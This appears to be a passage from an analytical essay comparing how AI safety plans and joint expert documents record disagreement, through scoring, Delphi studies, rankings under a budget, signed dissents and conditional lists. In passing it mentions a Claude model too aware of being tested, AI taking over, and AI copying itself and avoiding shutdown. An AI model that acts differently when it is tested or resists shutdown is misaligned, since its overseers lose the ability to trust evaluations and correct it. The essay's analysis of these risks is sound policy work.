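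Anthropic did much worse on its commitment to pause. Bowman wanted its safety policy to stop it from releasing or scaling up models if it could not show that the risks were under control. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Bowman had proposed testing such policies by asking whether another company that adopted one would still behave safely, or at least fail publicly, if the person in charge thought most concerns about advanced AI were nonsense. A policy without a firm commitment to pause is less likely to pass this test because it leaves more to that person's judgement. The commenter who criticised the security deadline had anticipated the difficulty, writing that Anthropic should either plan seriously for the possibility of destroying itself as a company, or prepare to continue below a reasonable standard of safety and be very clear that it was loosening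 its policy.

Anthropic has nonetheless shown some willingness to slow down. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed a training run. Bowman worried that a pause could threaten the company's survival and wanted it to prepare for one with no certain end, which would be a much harder test than delaying a single run.

At least one technical goal looks unmet. Bowman wanted Anthropic to show that its tests would stay reliable once models could recognise them, but the Singapore drafters' example of a Claude model that was too aware of being tested suggests this is still a problem. If tests cannot be trusted, more depends on interpretability, which Bowman hoped would provide some of the strongest evidence that a model was safe. The commenter gave interpretability less than a 10% chance of reducing risk tenfold.

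Bowman wanted respected outside organisations to judge whether a company's models are safe. The commenter thought Anthropic could do considerably more to create them than Bowman believed. METR now does some of these assessments, although companies still control much of what it can publish.

Amodei also proposed legislation in November. Laws could make the government, rather than Anthropic, responsible for some of Bowman's goals, including preparations for a pause. A leading company loses less from a pause if the law requires all of its leading competitors to pause too than if it pauses alone.

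### Public comment as a form of review

The Plan A team asked for comments before publication, but could ignore them. One commenter, who had co-written an earlier proposal called Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, complained that Plan A did not cite it, although it resembles Plan A's threat to destroy data centres. The commenter said the team had received the same feedback before the release. The team apologised for an oversight and promised a footnote.

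The threads contain few other promises to change the text.

| **Criticism of Plan A** | **Reply** | **Change made or promised** |
|---|---|---|
| The label "employment rate" misleads readers | No written reply in the thread | An explanatory note |
| The plan does not credit a similar proposal | An oversight | A footnote |
| The plan does not explain how AI becomes good at philosophy | The authors wish they had thought and written about it more carefully | None |
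| Governments have no procedure for settling disputes | The team would accept a better proposal | None |
| The ban on open-weight models is too strict | The plan would still work without it | None |

The authors added the small corrections to the scenario but made the larger concessions only in the comments. A policymaker who reads only the scenario will not learn that they consider the ban on open-weight models dispensable, or that they are dissatisfied with their treatment of philosophy. Readers had pointed out a similar gap in Bowman's checklist almost two years earlier, so public criticism of one list does not ensure that the next list's authors will address it.

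In a formal review, such as those behind the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, more of the effort goes into changing the text before publication. But outsiders usually cannot see which objections the drafters accepted or why they rejected the others. Under Plan A, anyone can read an objection, the reply and the critic's answer, and decide who had the better argument.

The two methods also involve different people. The Singapore organisers brought in staff of Chinese companies and officials from several governments, while public comment depends on who reads the post and has time to respond. One commenter noticed that Plan A distinguishes the interests of the President, Congress and American companies but treats China largely as a single actor. The deal might make ordinary Chinese people richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Mowshowitz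 wrote that the debate could use more Chinese perspectives. A formal review might have supplied them, although a Chinese official would probably not have discussed Xi's personal interests at a meeting of a hundred people.

Nobody checks public comments before they appear, so other readers have to check them afterwards. In the comments on Hobbhahn's plan, one person claimed that Google already kept its large models very secure. Another pointed out that, according to Google's published framework, its standard protections fell below the third level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. The first commenter was not convinced, and a reader without a background in computer security would have had trouble telling who was right.

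Joint documents also tend to have later editions, in which the drafters can respond to criticism that arrived too late for the first. The Singapore Consensus was in its second edition after a little over a year. When the AI Futures Project released Plan A, it said it would respond to critics first and was not sure what it would do next, though it might start another big scenario.

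## Ways to rank items and record dissent in a joint document

The organisers of joint documents have mostly asked contributors to comment on a draft. For a later edition, they could also collect scores, rankings or forecasts and publish the results, so that readers could see how much contributors differ. In *Ideometrics*, Rudan and Sheikh (2025) identified more than 70 methods used to generate, judge or rank ideas, but found little guidance on how to choose between them.

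The choice of method depends partly on which disagreements the organisers want to record. Contributors may disagree about how important an item is, whether a particular plan requires it, or which plan to follow.

### Scoring each item and publishing the spread

Health researchers often set priorities with a method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) counted more than 50 published applications. The organisers first decide whose health, which diseases, which places and what time frame the exercise will cover, and how much risk the funder will accept. Experts then propose research questions, and a larger group scores each one against the same criteria. The five standard criteria are whether researchers could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services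 could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.

On each criterion an expert answers yes (1 point), undecided (0.5) or no (0). Experts can also say that they know too little to judge, and the organisers leave those answers out of the score. With five equally weighted criteria, the two published figures for each question are:

*priority score* = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅) / 5

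*average expert agreement* = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5

Here m₁ is the average answer on the first criterion, and a₁ is the share of experts who gave the most common answer to it.

Majumdar, Keats and colleagues applied the method to Afghanistan in *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health* (2025). They wrote to 303 researchers who had published on health there, and 96 of them proposed 323 questions. After sorting and merging these, they had 56 questions on women's and children's health and nutrition, and 81 researchers scored at least some of them. The top question was what care is available for small or premature babies born in health facilities, with a priority score of 92% and agreement of 0.85. Agreement on the other questions was as low as 0.40.

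Majumdar and colleagues found that low-scoring questions also tended to have low agreement. Part of this is arithmetic. Every answer other than yes loses at least half a point, so a question can score 92% only if at least 84% of the counted answers are yes. The agreement figure therefore adds little at the top of the ranking. It is more useful in the middle, but there it can mislead. Suppose ten experts judge three items on one criterion:

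| **Item** | **Yes** | **Undecided** | **No** | **Priority score** | **Agreement** | **Standard deviation** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.49 |

Items A and C have the same score, although nobody rejects A and four experts reject C. The agreement figure correctly distinguishes them, but it makes C look less contested than B because it counts only the most common answer and ignores how far the other answers are from it. The standard deviation orders the items correctly. Organisers could also avoid the problem by printing the count for each answer.

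Either measure shows experts which items to discuss further. *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies* quotes an earlier description of the method as a way to "expose the issues of greatest agreement and controversy" so that experts can focus their later discussions on them.

The method is slow. The Afghan specialists proposed their questions in 2022 and scored them at the end of 2024. Only 27% of those invited took part in the scoring. The method also records disagreement only about importance, as the criteria define it. Like the average scores in the three-plan example, its figures do not show which items belong together.

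#### Scores for AI risks in 2025

The IAPS survey of research areas is the closest equivalent in AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger exercise that scored risks instead of research. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The co-authors include Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have all contributed to joint documents.

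For some questions, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus in advance as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% falling exactly on it. By this fairly strict test, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, are mainly responsible for dealing with many of the risks. A large group can therefore agree on who is responsible, at least in broad categories.

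The experts agreed much less about which risks matter most. The five most severe of the 24 risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank with confidence. Saeri and colleagues also asked each expert to name three top concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 27% of the answers, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. Saeri and colleagues call this "dispersion rather than consensus".

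The study also shows that scores can mislead when an item does not fit the criteria. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but the scale measured harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts wrote that their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant.

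### Ranking under a budget

An expert who scores each item separately can rate them all highly, but one who can name only three top concerns has to leave out some serious risks. American astronomers make a stricter choice about once a decade, when a US National Academies committee decides which observatories the government should build first.

For the Astro2020 survey, panels of astronomers chose the large projects that interested them most. The Aerospace Corporation, a contractor, then assessed the projects' costs and technical risks, according to the National Academies' *Independent Technical, Risk, and Cost Evaluation*. The National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010) had also spread its projects' costs over the coming decade, allowed for 3% annual inflation, and compared the total with the money the agencies could expect.

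Outside estimates put the flagship space telescopes proposed in Astro2020 at $10 billion to $20 billion each, with nearly two decades of development, so NASA could not build them all at once. SpaceNews reported that the committee put one large telescope first, at about $11 billion, followed by infrared and X-ray telescopes. The committee also wanted NASA to develop the technology before committing to construction, an order based partly on necessity because construction depends on the technology.

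The ranking has some force because US law requires NASA to take the surveys into account in its budget request, according to a background paper for the House Science Committee. Astronomers whose telescope comes third presumably find the ranking easier to accept if Congress would otherwise ignore all of them.

The main weakness is the cost estimates. The 2001 survey priced LISA, a space-based gravitational-wave detector, at $250 million. By 2010 the estimate was $2.4 billion. A committee might reasonably rank the same science first at the lower price and fifth at the higher one. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013) observes that describing a mission's value has always been easier than estimating its cost.

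AI safety research would be harder to cost than a telescope because it has no clear point of completion. Nobody can say what it would cost to develop alignment methods that work on AI systems that resist oversight, which the Singapore Consensus calls for. The drafters could instead set a fixed budget, asking each contributor to divide an imaginary $100 million among the seven policy areas, and then publish every allocation without names.

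The individual allocations would matter more than the total. The astronomers publish one ranking, which settles the disagreement about importance but doesn't show whose views were overruled. The individual allocations would show how many contributors gave child safety nothing and which areas the same person funded together.

### Rating a strategist's list item by item

A large group can also record what it thinks of each entry in a small team's list instead of writing its own. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team did this with "AGI Ruin", in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky lists 43 arguments for expecting powerful AI to kill everyone. They rated each argument on a scale from agree to disagree and published their comments.

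According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the raters agreed most about nine of the arguments, mostly rejected four, and split most sharply over 16. They largely accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems will appear only once AI is already dangerous. They disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether weak or narrow AI systems could be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and whether people could check any plan clever enough to save the world.

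Two of the rejected arguments were claims about what is necessary. Yudkowsky thinks someone must use AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, a large task that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The raters agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but most did not think this required a single dramatic act by a small group. One preferred better regulation and wider understanding of the risks. Yudkowsky also argued that a world that survives would probably have a plan by now, but the raters thought that kind of plan was probably unnecessary.

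If the list contains claims about necessity, this method can therefore record disagreement about them directly. It sometimes records disagreement about the plan too. When asked whether narrow AI would be insufficient, one rater wrote "Agree (assuming #4)", where #4 is the claim that the world cannot cooperate. Another disagreed because narrow AI might help people cooperate. The two may well have shared a view of what narrow AI can do but disagreed about what governments can do.

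Readers cannot check this, because the published table sorts the answers to each argument from agree to disagree, so a column does not show one person's answers. Readers cannot tell whether the raters who doubted international cooperation also thought a pivotal act necessary. The sorting protected the raters' anonymity, but labeling each rater with a random letter would have protected it nearly as well and shown which views the same raters held.

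The organisers also regretted using a single scale. People often accepted an argument as stated but thought it mattered little, and many of them chose "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Separate scores for whether a claim is true and how much it matters would have been clearer. About a year later, the person who ran the survey commented that several people had asked for the template but no other group seemed to have used it.

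Rating a list takes a few hours, far less time than drafting one, but raters are unlikely to notice missing steps. The Singapore contributors could give each step of Plan A two scores, one for whether the step would work and another for whether the plan would fail without it.

### Structured exchange between opposed groups

The DeepMind raters were colleagues and probably shared many assumptions. In April and May 2023, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people whose estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of 250. Half were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters* (generalists with an excellent record of prediction), and the other half were specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

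Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

| | **Before** | **After** |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall in the concerned group's estimates owed little to the debate. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either.

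The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

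In an invented example of a much better crux, one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. That person would raise their estimate to 30% if testers find them and lower it to 5% if they don't. The second thinks the chance is only 10%, and would move to 6.4% if testers find the abilities and 0.4% if they don't. The gap between the two estimates would shrink from 24 percentage points to less than five if testers found nothing, but would stay at nearly 24 if they found the abilities.

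This works only because the two people expect different results. If they thought the finding equally likely, they could not expect the answer to bring them closer on average. That helps explain why the real cruxes were weak. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed about extinction. Much of the disagreement in 2023 was about later events. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

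The study recorded disagreement about the size of a risk, which affects how important it is to reduce that risk. It did not cover what anyone should do, and the two groups may have differed less about that. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. To learn whether people think a measure is necessary, or which plan they prefer, organisers would have to ask them directly. For example, they could ask opponents of a treaty what evidence would convince them that nothing else could work.

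Each of the 22 participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, for a total of at least 550 hours. A hundred contributors to a joint document are unlikely to each spend that long, though a few could do so on behalf of the rest. Saeri and colleagues suggest such exchanges for disagreements that their study exposed but could not resolve. These exchanges may not produce agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of researchers who had worked with an opponent reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, while 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

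### Scenarios, forecasts and signed dissents

The International AI Safety Report uses a simpler method to accommodate people who expect different futures by including several scenarios. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes four from the OECD, in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 still needs people to give it detailed instructions and check its work. If it accelerates, AI equals or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals with little help. The writers call all four plausible, so a contributor who expects one of them does not have to argue for removing the others.

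But readers who are told only that four futures are plausible don't know how likely each one is. The first already looked much less likely by the end of 2026. Forecasts are more precise. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that they mainly doubted AI would get that good at research, and were readier to accept that progress would speed up if it did.

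People often prefer different plans because they disagree about the circumstances in which they will have to act, and scenarios and forecasts record that disagreement. Bengio and colleagues do not say what each scenario would require. A contributor who wants to spell out those requirements can ask for a signed dissent, as Ireland's nominee did over other matters in 2024.

Signed dissents can show readers who thinks which items are necessary, and why. Six of the ten members of the US commission on the causes of the 2008 financial crisis endorsed its main report in January 2011. Three others complained that the majority had listed too many causes without separating the essential ones from the minor ones, and published their own list of ten causes. The remaining member, Peter Wallison, argued that the crisis would not have happened without the government's housing policy.

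However, the members split along party lines, which made it easy for politicians to ignore whichever part they disliked. Governments that sponsor a joint document on AI might fear the same. Dissents also show only the objections of people who care enough to write them, so they are a poor guide to how many contributors have milder doubts.

### Conditional lists

A *conditional list* states, for each plan, which items people need if they follow it. The three planners in the earlier example could not agree on a single item, but they could all have signed a document with three separate lists if they agreed on what each plan involves.

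Ordinary scores cannot do this, because each score has to combine how likely people are to follow each plan with how useful the item would be if they did. Suppose four experts score verification equipment out of ten. They all think it is worthless unless the US and China pursue a deal, so each expert's score is their estimate of the chance that the two countries pursue one, multiplied by the equipment's value if they do.

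| **Expert** | **Chance of a deal** | **Value if there is a deal** | **Score** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Chen | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Dina | 80% | 2.5 | 2 |

Ana and Ben's scores differ by six points, and so do Chen and Dina's. Ana and Ben disagree about politics, but they agree completely about the equipment and could both sign the sentence "if governments pursue a deal, they need verification". Chen and Dina agree about politics but disagree about the equipment, so a technical trial might settle their dispute, though not Ana and Ben's. Publishing the spread of the scores would not help a reader tell the two disputes apart, because the spreads are identical.

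None of the joint documents compared here contains a conditional list, although small teams have written some, including Greenblatt's five plans and MIRI's research questions for four government responses. Saeri and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking experts for two sets of estimates, one in which organisations and governments continue as before and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% in the first case and about 12% in the second. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, so the estimates don't show which measures the experts expect to help.

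To produce a real conditional list, organisers would need to describe perhaps five plans in enough detail that all contributors understood them the same way. Contributors would mark each item as required, helpful or unnecessary under each plan. They would separately say how likely each plan is and which one they favour, since someone may favour a treaty but expect it to fail. Thirty items and five plans would mean 150 judgements per person, so organisers would probably have to let people skip unfamiliar subjects, as Saeri and colleagues did.

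Officials might also be reluctant to sign. A Chinese or American official could object to a page headed "If both governments halt AI development", even if the page did not recommend a halt. The Singapore Consensus also excludes policy research. The organisers could describe circumstances instead of policies, as the OECD does, and ask what researchers should do if they have ten years before superintelligence, or only one. Officials could accept these headings more easily. But the number of years depends partly on what those governments decide, so the headings would leave out the choice that people most disagree about.
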